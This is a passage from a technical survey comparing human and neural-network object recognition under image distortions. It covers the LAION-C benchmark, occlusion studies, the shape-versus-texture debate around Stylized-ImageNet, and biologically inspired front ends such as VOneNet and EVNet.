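| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 |

People and models were close on the three distortions that scramble the whole picture. The best person beat the best model on mosaics and matched it on glitched pictures. People also beat every model when the vertical lines were strongest. The models' overall lead came from the other three distortions, where the best model was 18 to 41 percentage points ahead of the best person.

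Of the 18 models with detailed results on LAION-C, nine beat the average person and four beat the best person's overall score. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both between the average and the best person. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%, compared with 81.2% on clean ImageNet pictures.

Large CNNs can do almost as well as large transformers on this test. ConvNeXt-XXL, a CNN first trained on about two billion LAION pictures, scored 54.8%, and ViT-H, a transformer first trained on the same collection, scored 57.3%. A much smaller transformer first trained on those pictures scored only 36.4%. Another small transformer, trained on the far smaller ImageNet-21k collection, scored 47.1%, about the same as the average person. A model can therefore reach human-level accuracy on this test without a huge training set, and having one doesn't guarantee that accuracy.

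Such low scores could mean that the distortions destroyed the information needed to recognise the object. To find out, Li and colleagues trained the ViT-H further on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the LAION-C distortions applied.

| Test pictures | ViT-H before (%) | ViT-H after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
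| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Undistorted | 99.8 | 99.2 |

The distorted pictures therefore contain enough information for much higher scores than the original models or people achieved. But Li and colleagues think the retrained model probably relies on cues that people don't use, so the scores don't measure how well a person could do with practice.

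### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

Error consistency between the models and people ranged from about 0, the chance level, to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, because they succeed by using different strategies from people. GPT-4o's mistakes on the Stickers pictures fit this account, since it typically named something shown on the stickers instead of the larger object behind them.

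The upper end of this range is hard to interpret because only one person judged each picture, so there is no measure of how well people agree with each other on LAION-C. In the 2021 experiments, agreement between people was only around 0.4.

Mixing easy and hard pictures can also raise the score. Suppose two observers are each right on 90% of mildly distorted pictures and 10% of severely distorted ones, and their errors are independent at each level. In an equal mixture, both are right half the time, so chance predicts 50% agreement. They actually agree on 82%, which gives

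κ = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64,

even though they have no tendency to fail on the same pictures within a level. Li and colleagues compared each model with the full list of human answers, which covers all intensities. Their figures may therefore overstate how often people and models find the same individual pictures difficult, which would strengthen their conclusion.

### Testing the headline result

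Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the best human score overall, 55.2%, combines results from different people. The top model score, 67.5%, comes from a single network, EVA-G. This scoring favours people overall. But only about six people saw each distortion, and a larger group would probably have included someone better. Such a person could easily reverse the models' three-point lead on vertical lines, though probably not a lead of 35 or 40 points.

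Viewing time is a smaller problem in the LAION-C experiment than in earlier comparisons, because people had 2.5 seconds instead of the usual 200 milliseconds. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed 24 people computer-made objects, some upright and some rotated into unusual poses, and asked them to choose between two names. On the rotated objects, people scored 69.8% after a 40-millisecond glimpse and 98.9% with unlimited time. With no limit, they took 2.0 seconds on average. People in the LAION-C experiment therefore probably had enough time for most pictures, though some badly hidden objects might take longer.

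The background is a more serious concern. Geometric shapes hide 62% to 93% of the object, depending on intensity, and stickers hide 66% to 92%. Li and colleagues suspect that models recognise some of these pictures from the small pieces of background still visible. For example, a patch of water makes "boat" or "fish" more likely even if the object is hidden. Correct answers reached this way are weak evidence that a model can recognise a damaged object.

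Ollikka and colleagues removed this cue by showing every object without a background. The best of five vision networks scored 70.1% on the rotated objects, far below people with unlimited time. The researchers had chosen nearly half of these poses because another network failed on them, but on the remaining poses the best network scored 82%, while people were almost perfect. Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, scored 97.7% on all the rotated objects. Rotation is a different problem from stickers, so these results don't show how much the background helped on LAION-C. A more direct test would show LAION-C objects on plain backgrounds.

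Training may also have helped some models. EVA-G learned partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures, which Li and colleagues suggest may help with hidden objects. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a large BEiT-v2 model trained in a similar way scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

### Why another 2025 study found a larger gap

In a paper published the same year as LAION-C, Shen and colleagues concluded that the gap between people and networks was larger than earlier tests had shown. The two results are compatible because the studies differ in several ways.

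The most important difference is probably the choice of models. At least eight of the 21 networks that Shen and colleagues tested were versions of ResNet-50, and most of the 21 were trained on ImageNet. Only one was a CLIP model, a small one, and none was an EVA model. The two studies agree on similar models. ResNet-50 was well behind people in both. The small CLIP model did not match people in Shen and colleagues' study, and a model of the same design trained on LAION scored 36.4% on LAION-C, below the average person's 47.0%.

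The choice of models cannot be the whole explanation, because even the largest DINOv2 did not match people at every level of damage in the study by Shen and colleagues. The distortions also matter, because people had their largest lead on blur, which LAION-C does not include. Xu and colleagues likewise found that people often outperform models under strong blur. People probably have far more practice with blur than with mosaics or checkerboards of light and dark.

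The two studies also scored networks differently. Shen and colleagues scored a network's shortfalls and its leads over people separately, so a lead at one level of damage could not offset a shortfall at another. Li and colleagues averaged over damage levels, which allowed such offsetting. Viewing time cannot explain the disagreement. Shen and colleagues showed each picture for only 200 milliseconds, which should have made people look worse, yet people did better against the models in their study than in Li and colleagues' study.

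Together, the two studies suggest that the best large models now match or beat people on many artificial distortions, though people may still do better on blur. A direct comparison would test the same people and the newest models on both sets of distortions.

### Hidden objects

A separate experiment supports the LAION-C results for hidden objects. In *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with circular masks that left between 7% and 100% of the picture visible. They tested 24 models and 27 people, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. Several models were more accurate than people on the partly hidden objects, most clearly the vision-language models. Networks trained on pictures alone, with less data, lost accuracy quickly as more of the picture was covered.

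Tousi and colleagues suggest that language helps a model to infer the hidden parts. But their comparison does not separate the effect of language from that of training data, and one model trained on more than 100 million pictures without text also beat people. Fang and colleagues had already found that captions explained little of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. Tousi and colleagues acknowledge that the short viewing time may also have limited people's performance.

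Even the most accurate models mixed up different categories than people did. The two best agreed with people only about half as much as people agreed with each other. Vision-language models made sensible mistakes, such as confusing dogs with bears. Many vision-only models tended to answer "clock" or "bottle", apparently because the round masks resembled parts of these objects.

The colour of whatever hides the object also matters. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) placed stripes over 80 photographs. The stripes were black, matched the object's colours or matched the colours of its surroundings. The 165 people in the final analysis judged whether two briefly shown pictures contained the same kind of object. They were right on 93.0% of trials without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes and 85.5% with stripes that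 matched the surroundings. The small difference between the last two figures was statistically significant. Most transformers also did worst when the stripes matched the surroundings, whereas older CNNs did worst with black stripes. The models had to choose among 1,000 labels, so these patterns can be compared with people's results but the models' accuracies cannot.

### Comparisons with newer multimodal models

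GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now several generations old. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested newer models, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 80 filled black silhouettes. They compared the models with published answers from ten people, who averaged 71.9% correct. Of the 45 models, 34 scored higher, including 21 of the 23 commercial ones.

Four of these models also made errors about as consistent with people's as people's were with each other. Human–human error consistency was 0.489, and the four models had these results:

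| Model | Accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1 | 0.493 |

This is a change from earlier studies, in which no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other across a range of distortions. But 80 pictures are too few to rank the models reliably, and the four highest of the 45 values probably reflect some luck. Newer versions were not consistently more human-like, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 0.389. The silhouettes and human answers have been public for years, so the models' training data may include them. The main limitation is that silhouettes are a single kind of picture, so the result may not extend to noise, blur or the LAION-C distortions.

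People remain slightly ahead on a related task, identifying the distortion instead of the object. In *DistortBench* (2026), people scored 65.7%, the best of 18 vision-language models scored 61.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%. The human score comes from only three people judging 256 pictures. The differences were largest on particular distortions, such as the excessive smoothing left by noise removal, which people recognised in 83.3% of cases and the models in 26.2% on average.

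## Stylized-ImageNet: does relying on shape make a network robust?

People and networks often fail on different pictures, which suggests that they rely on different cues. An influential proposal is that people recognise an object mainly by its shape, while CNNs trained on ImageNet recognise it mainly by its texture, such as fur or feathers. Since many corruptions damage texture, a network that learned to rely on shape might be robust to many of them.

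### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the proposal with pictures whose shape and texture indicate different objects. One shows a cat with an elephant's wrinkled grey skin. People still see a cat, but a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

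The researchers made these cue-conflict pictures by style transfer, in which a program gradually alters an image until it combines the layout of one picture with the texture of another. They started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all of which four standard CNNs classified correctly. The 16 shape categories and 16 texture categories form 256 pairs, and five pictures per pair gave 1,280 in total. In 80 of these the shape and the texture belong to the same category, so the researchers left them out of the score:

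shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Ten people were told that there was no right or wrong answer, then saw each picture briefly and chose a category. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people, told to ignore the shape and name the texture, still often chose the shape.

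The shape-bias score ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. On 100 pictures, a network that gives 40 shape answers and 10 texture answers has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that gives 8 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 90 that match neither.

### Replacing texture with paint

To make texture useless as a cue, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet. They gave each photograph the style of one painting, chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. They used a faster kind of style transfer, which changes the activity inside a network. If x is the activity of one filter at some point in the photograph, the new activity is

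x′ = σₛ × (x − μₚ) / σₚ + μₛ,

where μₚ and σₚ are the filter's mean and standard deviation over the photograph, and μₛ and σₛ are the same quantities for the painting. The filter still responds most strongly in the same places, which preserves the object's outline, but its overall level and variation now come from the painting. The program then converts the altered activity back into a picture. A lemur may end up with the brushwork of a seascape, and another lemur with that of a portrait, so the texture no longer helps to predict the label.

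Small patches of an image are much less useful for classifying stylised pictures than ordinary ones. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of stylised ones, even after training on them. An unrestricted ResNet-50 trained on the stylised pictures reached 79% on them, and the training raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%.

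| Training images (ResNet-50) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7 | 73.8 |

Training on both sets lowered the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions, although neither set contained any of them. The network trained only on stylised pictures also beat the ordinary one on almost all the Tübingen distortions except blur.

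Geirhos and colleagues drew a causal conclusion, stated in their title: "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". They argue that a network can succeed on ImageNet by texture alone, so training gives it little pressure to learn anything else. Noise, rain and snow destroy the texture it depends on, but shape survives most of these changes, so a network that uses shape should cope even with corruptions absent from its training. They suggest that this also explains why people are so robust. The theory is attractive because it attributes many failures to one cause and offers a remedy that needs no new architecture.

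The network trained only on stylised pictures had a very high shape bias, but in the paper's own table its mCE was slightly worse than the ordinary network's. It did better on noise and worse on defocus blur, brightness and JPEG compression. The clear improvement came from training on a mix of stylised and ordinary pictures, which is also a form of data augmentation. Repainting every photograph in a random style makes the training pictures far more varied, and that might improve robustness whether or not the network learns to use shape.

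### Shape without variety, and variety without shape

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these two explanations in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained a small ResNet on 20 ImageNet classes. Besides ordinary and stylised photographs, they used edge maps, which are black-and-white line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. An edge map keeps the shape and removes the texture without adding variety of style. They also painted styles onto the edge maps, and blended those stylised edges half and half with the original photographs, which restores the natural texture.

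Each network except the ordinary one trained first on its special pictures, then on those pictures and ordinary photographs together. All the networks had a clean accuracy of about 87%. The shape-bias column below applies the usual formula to each network's answer counts on 100 cue-conflict pictures.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) |
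|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edges blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures by almost three points. Training on the blended pictures gave the best accuracy on corrupted pictures, with far fewer shape answers than any other special training. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles makes the network robust and that the shape bias is mostly a by-product.

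They describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs. It did give more shape answers, but it also gave more texture answers, and it scored lower on the usual ratio. A second test supports their description. When they cut pictures into an 8 × 8 grid and shuffled the pieces, the edge-map network was 11% accurate and the stylised one 18%, so the edge-map network depended more on an intact shape. The main conclusion holds under either measure, since edge maps raised both the number of shape answers and the ratio without improving robustness.

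The clearest evidence that variety helps comes from a repeat of the experiment with DenseNet-121. Blending plain edges with photographs raised accuracy on corrupted images from 62.7% to 65.0%, while blending in stylised edges raised it to 79.0%. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings. Results with ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 were similar. In a larger test with 200 classes, adding edge maps before stylised photographs increased the number of shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880, but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 52.4% to 47.7%.

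The comparison was uneven because, during the second stage of training, edge maps had only a hundredth of the weight of photographs, whereas stylised photographs had full weight. This may have reduced the robustness of the networks trained on edge maps. Edge maps are also a crude form of shape information, and a network that uses shape the way people do might still be robust. The experiments do show that increasing shape bias doesn't always increase robustness to corruptions.

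In another experiment, Mummadi and colleagues froze all the filters of a network trained on photographs and adjusted only the scale and offset that its normalisation layers apply to each filter's output. Adjusting these on blurred pictures raised accuracy under Gaussian blur from 43% to 77%. Adjusting them on stylised pictures instead doubled the number of shape answers. This isn't a fair robustness test, because the network trains on the test corruption, but it suggests that the network already had useful features that had too little influence on its answers.

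### Forty-eight versions of one network

Results from a few training methods cannot show how shape bias and robustness are related in general. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training method and were trained without any images from outside ImageNet. The table shows six of them. Its ImageNet-C figures cover 19 corruptions, the standard 15 plus the four extra ones.

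| Training method | Shape bias (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 24.1 |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 30.1 |
| Strongest adversarial training | 72 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 18.6 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 52 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 32.6 |
| PRIME | 32 | 76.9 | 55.3 | 29.8 |
| Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 17 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 28.4 |

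The modern recipe produced a lower shape bias than ordinary training, but its accuracy on corrupted pictures was nine percentage points higher. The two networks with the highest shape bias in the table had the lowest accuracy on corrupted pictures, but they also had by far the lowest accuracy on clean ones. Accuracy fell by only 20 percentage points from clean to corrupted pictures for the stylised network, compared with 35 for the ordinary one. This smaller drop had no practical benefit, because the stylised network still classified fewer corrupted pictures correctly.

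The strongest evidence that shape bias helps comes from drawings. The network trained on stylised pictures beat the ordinary one by six points on sketches, although its accuracy on clean images was 16 points lower. Among networks without adversarial training, Gavrikov and Keuper found that shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on a group of three tests made up of sketches, artistic renditions and stylised pictures. They found no such correlation for their other groups of tests, including the one that contained ImageNet-C. Part of the correlation may be an artefact, because one of the three tests is Stylized-ImageNet, which favours networks trained on stylised pictures.

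Among the adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of around 50% did best on drawings and against attacks, and stronger training made both results worse. A high shape bias can therefore come from adversarial training that is too strong. Hoak, Li and McDaniel also found in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* that certain tests of shape and texture processing predicted resistance to attacks across 144 models, but that result does not extend to noise or fog.

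*Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) still cites many studies as evidence that a high shape bias makes networks more robust to unfamiliar data. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute such findings partly to comparisons that mixed different architectures or looked at only one kind of training or test. Several correlations disappeared once they held the architecture fixed. Their study is also correlational and covers mostly one architecture, so it can't rule out that relying on shape helps in some other design. But it does show that shape bias poorly predicts which of two ResNet-50s will handle corruptions better.

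### Are CNNs biased towards texture at all?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenge the first half of the theory as well. They object that the cue-conflict pictures favour texture answers from networks and shape answers from people:

- The texture often includes pieces of outline and colour from its source. A "clock" texture, for example, may contain whole clock faces.
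- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture receives more evidence for the texture category.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives further examples of texture cues that contain object outlines. A control test in the original experiments also lends some support to the second objection. Geirhos and colleagues filled object silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the CNNs' texture bias was weaker. They considered these images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated in them.

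Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, without putting cues in conflict, and recorded how much of its accuracy each person or network kept. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges, and suppressed colour by turning the picture grey. They suppressed shape by cutting the picture into squares and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid disrupted the overall outline ("global shape"), and a 6 × 6 grid also broke up parts such as ears and wheels ("local shape"). Twenty people and 12 networks classified versions of the same 800 photographs.

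| Observer | Global shape disrupted (%) | Local shape disrupted (%) | Texture smoothed (%) | Colour removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (ViT) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Each figure is the share of its original accuracy that the observer kept. The basic ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy without fine texture and 72% when shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this dependence. The same architecture can also rely on different cues depending on its training images. ResNet-50s trained on satellite pictures relied more on texture, and those trained on medical pictures relied more on colour.

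These results are inconclusive because the two kinds of suppression were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture information, while shuffling on a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape information. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore still lose more from the shuffling. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares. In a control experiment with an 8 × 8 grid, drawing those edges over an intact picture reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, while shuffling reduced it to 7%, so the edges explain a good part of the loss but not all of it. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that some modern training recipes cut out or swap parts of pictures, which may have prepared those networks for shuffled squares.

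The two studies also disagree less than their titles suggest. Burgert and colleagues deny that texture bias is inherent in CNNs, but Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed it to the ImageNet training data and shown that other data could reverse it. Their definitions also overlap, since Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. In the suppression experiment, smoothing texture still reduced the basic ResNet-50's performance far more than people's, so the network did depend more on texture. The results of both studies fit a network that relies on several kinds of small local detail and uses the whole outline less than people do.

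### Reading a shape-bias score

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a cue-conflict test measures which cue determines the network's answer when shape and texture disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on either. A network may hold plenty of information about shape in its middle layers and still classify an image by its texture. In a foggy photograph of a cat, the remaining shape and texture both indicate a cat, so the network doesn't have to choose between them. Recognition then depends on how much usable evidence the fog leaves, which the cue-conflict score does not measure.

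The shape-bias score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with understanding shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wolff and colleagues in which blurring an ordinary classifier's input was enough to reproduce part of the shape-bias advantage of generative models, which learn what images look like as well as how to label them. Blurring removes fine texture, so the classifier labels more images by shape because it has less texture to use.

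More direct measurements may predict robustness better. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) tests networks on pictures reduced to particular cues. Its robustness estimates from these pictures correlated strongly with actual robustness averaged over corruptions. The estimates also worked for high-pass filtering, which leaves only fine detail, while the paper's cue-conflict scores did not.

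Researchers have reported greater reliance on shape as a benefit of simulating early vision and of training that imitates infant sight. A higher shape-bias score is a reason to test such a network on drawings, where relying on shape most plausibly helps. To support a claim about noise, blur or fog, researchers need to measure the network's accuracy on those corruptions and compare it with that of a network trained on equally varied pictures.

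## VOneNet and EVNets: a simulated early visual system in front of a CNN

VOneNet and EVNet place a simulation of early vision between the picture and an ordinary CNN. Its settings come from measurements in monkeys, and training adjusts only the layers after it. Both designs raise average accuracy on corrupted pictures by one to three percentage points but lower clean accuracy by more. Ordinary data augmentation helps much more with corruptions and need not lower clean accuracy.

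Dapello and colleagues developed VOneNet after measuring how well the internal activity of 30 trained CNNs predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1. Networks that predicted the neurons better were also more accurate under weak adversarial attacks (r = 0.85), which suggested that imitating V1 more closely would help a network resist attacks. The correlation did not include accuracy on images with fog or camera noise.

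### An image's path through VOneNet

The V1 block replaces the first few layers of a ResNet-50. A photograph of bananas passes through it as follows:

1. The block applies 512 Gabor filters at each of 56 × 56 positions. If x′ is the distance across a filter's stripes and y′ the distance along them, the filter's weight at that point is proportional to exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) × cos(2πfx′ + φ). Here f sets how fine the stripes are, φ shifts them sideways, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the size and shape of the patch. The researchers drew each filter's orientation, fineness, size and shape at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in monkeys.
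2. Half of the filters act as simple cells, which pass on positive responses and replace negative ones with zero. The other half act as complex cells. A complex cell combines its filter's response a with the response b of a second filter, whose stripes lie a quarter of a cycle further along, to give √((a² + b²)/2). If the edge of a banana moves slightly, a and b might change from 3 and 4 to 5 and 0, but the result stays at about 3.5.
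3. The block scales the responses to match the number of spikes that V1 neurons fire in 25 milliseconds, which is 0.324 on average. It then adds random noise with a variance equal to the response, as in real neurons. For an average response, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, so it is larger than the response itself.
4. A trained layer compresses the 512 results to the number that ResNet-50 expects, and the rest of ResNet-50 classifies the picture.

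The noise stays on during testing, so the same photograph produces slightly different activity every time. Later layers can still recognise the object in it because they combine many noisy responses.

### Better on noisy pictures, worse in fog

VOneNet's overall gain on ImageNet-C was only 1.2 points, but this average hides large gains and losses. Grouping the accuracies for single corruptions into the four standard families gives these averages:

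| Corruption family | ResNet-50 (%) | VOneNet (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 27.3 | 33.3 | +6.0 |
| Blur | 34.3 | 36.2 | +1.9 |
| Weather | 44.3 | 38.6 | −5.7 |
| Digital | 46.4 | 50.4 | +4.0 |
| All fifteen | 38.8 | 40.0 | +1.2 |

The gain on blur came entirely from frosted glass, where accuracy rose from 26.1% to 35.7%. Accuracy on the other three blurs fell slightly. Among the digital corruptions, accuracy rose by 16 points on pixelated pictures and fell by 10 on low-contrast ones. The largest loss was on fog, from 43.6% to 30.1%. VOneNet did better on several corruptions that damage fine detail, and much worse on the two that mainly reduce contrast.

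To find out which parts were responsible, the researchers changed one part of the V1 block at a time and retrained the whole network. The table shows the effect of each change, in percentage points, compared with the full VOneNet.

| Change to the V1 block | Corruptions | Adversarial attacks | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn evenly, not from V1 data | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
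| No filters for fine detail | +1.9 | −3.8 | −4.7 |
| No filters for coarse detail | −0.7 | −1.6 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | +0.6 | −4.5 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −4.8 | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| No noise | +1.5 | −30.6 | +2.6 |

Dapello and colleagues conclude that all the components contribute to robustness. This holds for their combined score, which averages results on attacks and corruptions. But three of the six changes they made to the components improved the network's performance on corruptions.

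The internal noise matters most. Without it, the network loses most of its resistance to attacks but becomes more accurate on both corrupted and clean pictures. Accuracy improved most in fog (12 points) and under low contrast (10 points), so the noise accounts for most of the accuracy VOneNet loses there. This is probably because the noise shrinks more slowly than the signal. Its standard deviation is the square root of the response, so if fog cuts a response to a quarter, the noise falls only to a half.

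The noise did help with some corruptions. Removing it lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on frosted glass and by 4 points each on pixelated and JPEG-compressed pictures. But training with internal noise doesn't explain the gain on noisy photographs, because accuracy on them rose by about two points when the noise was removed. That rise is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the noise may make no difference there. The fixed filters are the more likely cause of the gain.

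### Adding a retina and LGN

EVNet, by Piper and colleagues, sends the picture through a model of the retina and LGN before the V1 block. This subcortical block has four channels. Three imitate parvocellular (P) cells, which respond to fine detail and to colour contrasts such as red against green. The fourth imitates magnocellular (M) cells, which respond to coarser patterns and ignore colour.

The first step is light adaptation. If x is a pixel's value and m is the mean over the whole picture, the adapted value is

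x₁ = (x − m) / m.

Suppose half of a picture has a brightness of 0.2 and the other half 0.6, so the mean is 0.4. The adapted values are −0.5 and +0.5. Dimmer light would not change them, but fog does, because it adds light as well as reducing contrast. Mixing the picture equally with a pale grey of 0.9 gives 0.55 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.65, and the adapted values shrink to about −0.15 and +0.15.

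The next step is centre-surround filtering, which weights the light at distance r by the difference of bell curves described earlier, exp(−r²/a²) − k · exp(−r²/b²). On a picture 224 pixels wide, a P cell's centre radius a is a little over one pixel and its surround radius b is about nine. The filter therefore sharpens edges and smooths out some of the finest speckle.

Contrast normalisation follows. If x₂ is the filter's response, the normalised response is

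x₃ = x₂ / (c + √A)ⁿ,

where A is a weighted average of the squared responses nearby, and c and n are constants. In the example above, suppose that filtering leaves the values unchanged, that nearby responses are equally strong, and that c = 0.1 and n = 1. The response is then 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, in clear air and 0.15/0.25, or about 0.6, in fog. Fog has removed about 70% of the adapted signal but less than 30% of the normalised one.

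Finally, the block adds noise. Its output goes to the V1 block, which also adds noise, and then to the rest of ResNet-50.

Piper and colleagues chose the constants with a search program that compared the simulated cells with six measured properties of LGN neurons. The program used striped test patterns and no corrupted photographs, so it could not tune the block to ImageNet-C. The simulated cells matched some properties better than others. The centre of a P cell had a radius of 0.041 degrees of visual angle, compared with 0.042 in monkeys, but the surrounding region that inhibits the cell had a radius of 0.226 degrees instead of 0.564.

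### What the extra stage gains

The researchers trained every design three times on ImageNet, with these average results:

| Network | Clean (%) | All corruptions (%) | Noise (%) | Blur (%) | Weather (%) | Digital (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4 | 38.8 | 29.2 | 34.6 | 36.1 | 49.5 |
| With V1 block | 72.9 | 40.4 | 35.9 | 34.8 | 32.6 | 52.2 |
| EVNet | 70.4 | 41.9 | 39.6 | 37.5 | 30.6 | 53.5 |

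The family averages are consistent with the overall figures only if brightness counts as a digital corruption, so the weather column seems to cover only snow, frost and fog. It is not comparable with the weather row in the VOneNet table.

Each biological stage raised overall accuracy on corruptions by about 1.5 points, lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered accuracy in bad weather. Better accuracy on noise accounts for about two points of EVNet's three-point gain, though noise makes up a fifth of the benchmark. The same pattern appeared when the researchers put the front end before two other CNNs. With EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on corruptions rose from 30.3% to 34.1%, while accuracy in bad weather fell from 29.1% to 24.3% and clean accuracy from 68.1% to 61.4%. With the small CORnet-Z, accuracy on corruptions rose by 3.3 points and clean accuracy fell by 8.5.

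These gains over a matched network are real, but much easier methods can produce larger ones. When Rusak and colleagues added well-tuned Gaussian noise to a ResNet-50's training pictures, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by 10 points and clean accuracy fell by only 0.2. Part of VOneNet's benefit may also come simply from blurring. In an ablation, leaving out the filters for fine detail, which has much the same effect as blurring the picture, raised VOneNet's accuracy on corruptions to 41.9%, the same as EVNet's. A network with ordinary blur in place of the biological filters would be a useful control.

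EVNet also relies more on shape, with a shape bias of 48.9%, compared with 18.8% for ResNet-50 and 31.6% with the V1 block alone. However, accuracy on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch fell slightly, from 23.3% to 22.7%. Average accuracy on the five domain-shift tests rose from 33.4% to 38.1%, but about four-fifths of that gain came from ImageNet-Drawing and ImageNet-Cartoon, in which a program redraws ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, which contains real artworks, the gain was 2.7 points. The front end therefore copes well with certain computer-made changes to photographs, but there is much less evidence that it helps with drawings made by people.

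### Combined with PRIME

A biological front end could still be worthwhile if it added to the benefit of data augmentation. Piper and colleagues tested this by training all three designs with PRIME, which alters training images in varied random ways.

| Network trained with PRIME | Clean (%) | Corruptions (%) | Domain shifts (%) | Adversarial attacks (%) | Average of last three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
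| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 14.3 | 36.5 |
| With V1 block | 74.0 | 53.4 | 44.3 | 28.7 | 42.1 |
| EVNet | 72.0 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 30.7 | 42.7 |

The paper's main result is the 6.2-point gain in the last column, from 36.5% to 42.7%, which the researchers present as evidence that biological design and augmentation complement each other. About nine-tenths of that gain comes from adversarial attacks, where EVNet's advantage over ResNet-50 is 16.4 points, compared with 1.4 on domain shifts and 0.6 on corruptions.

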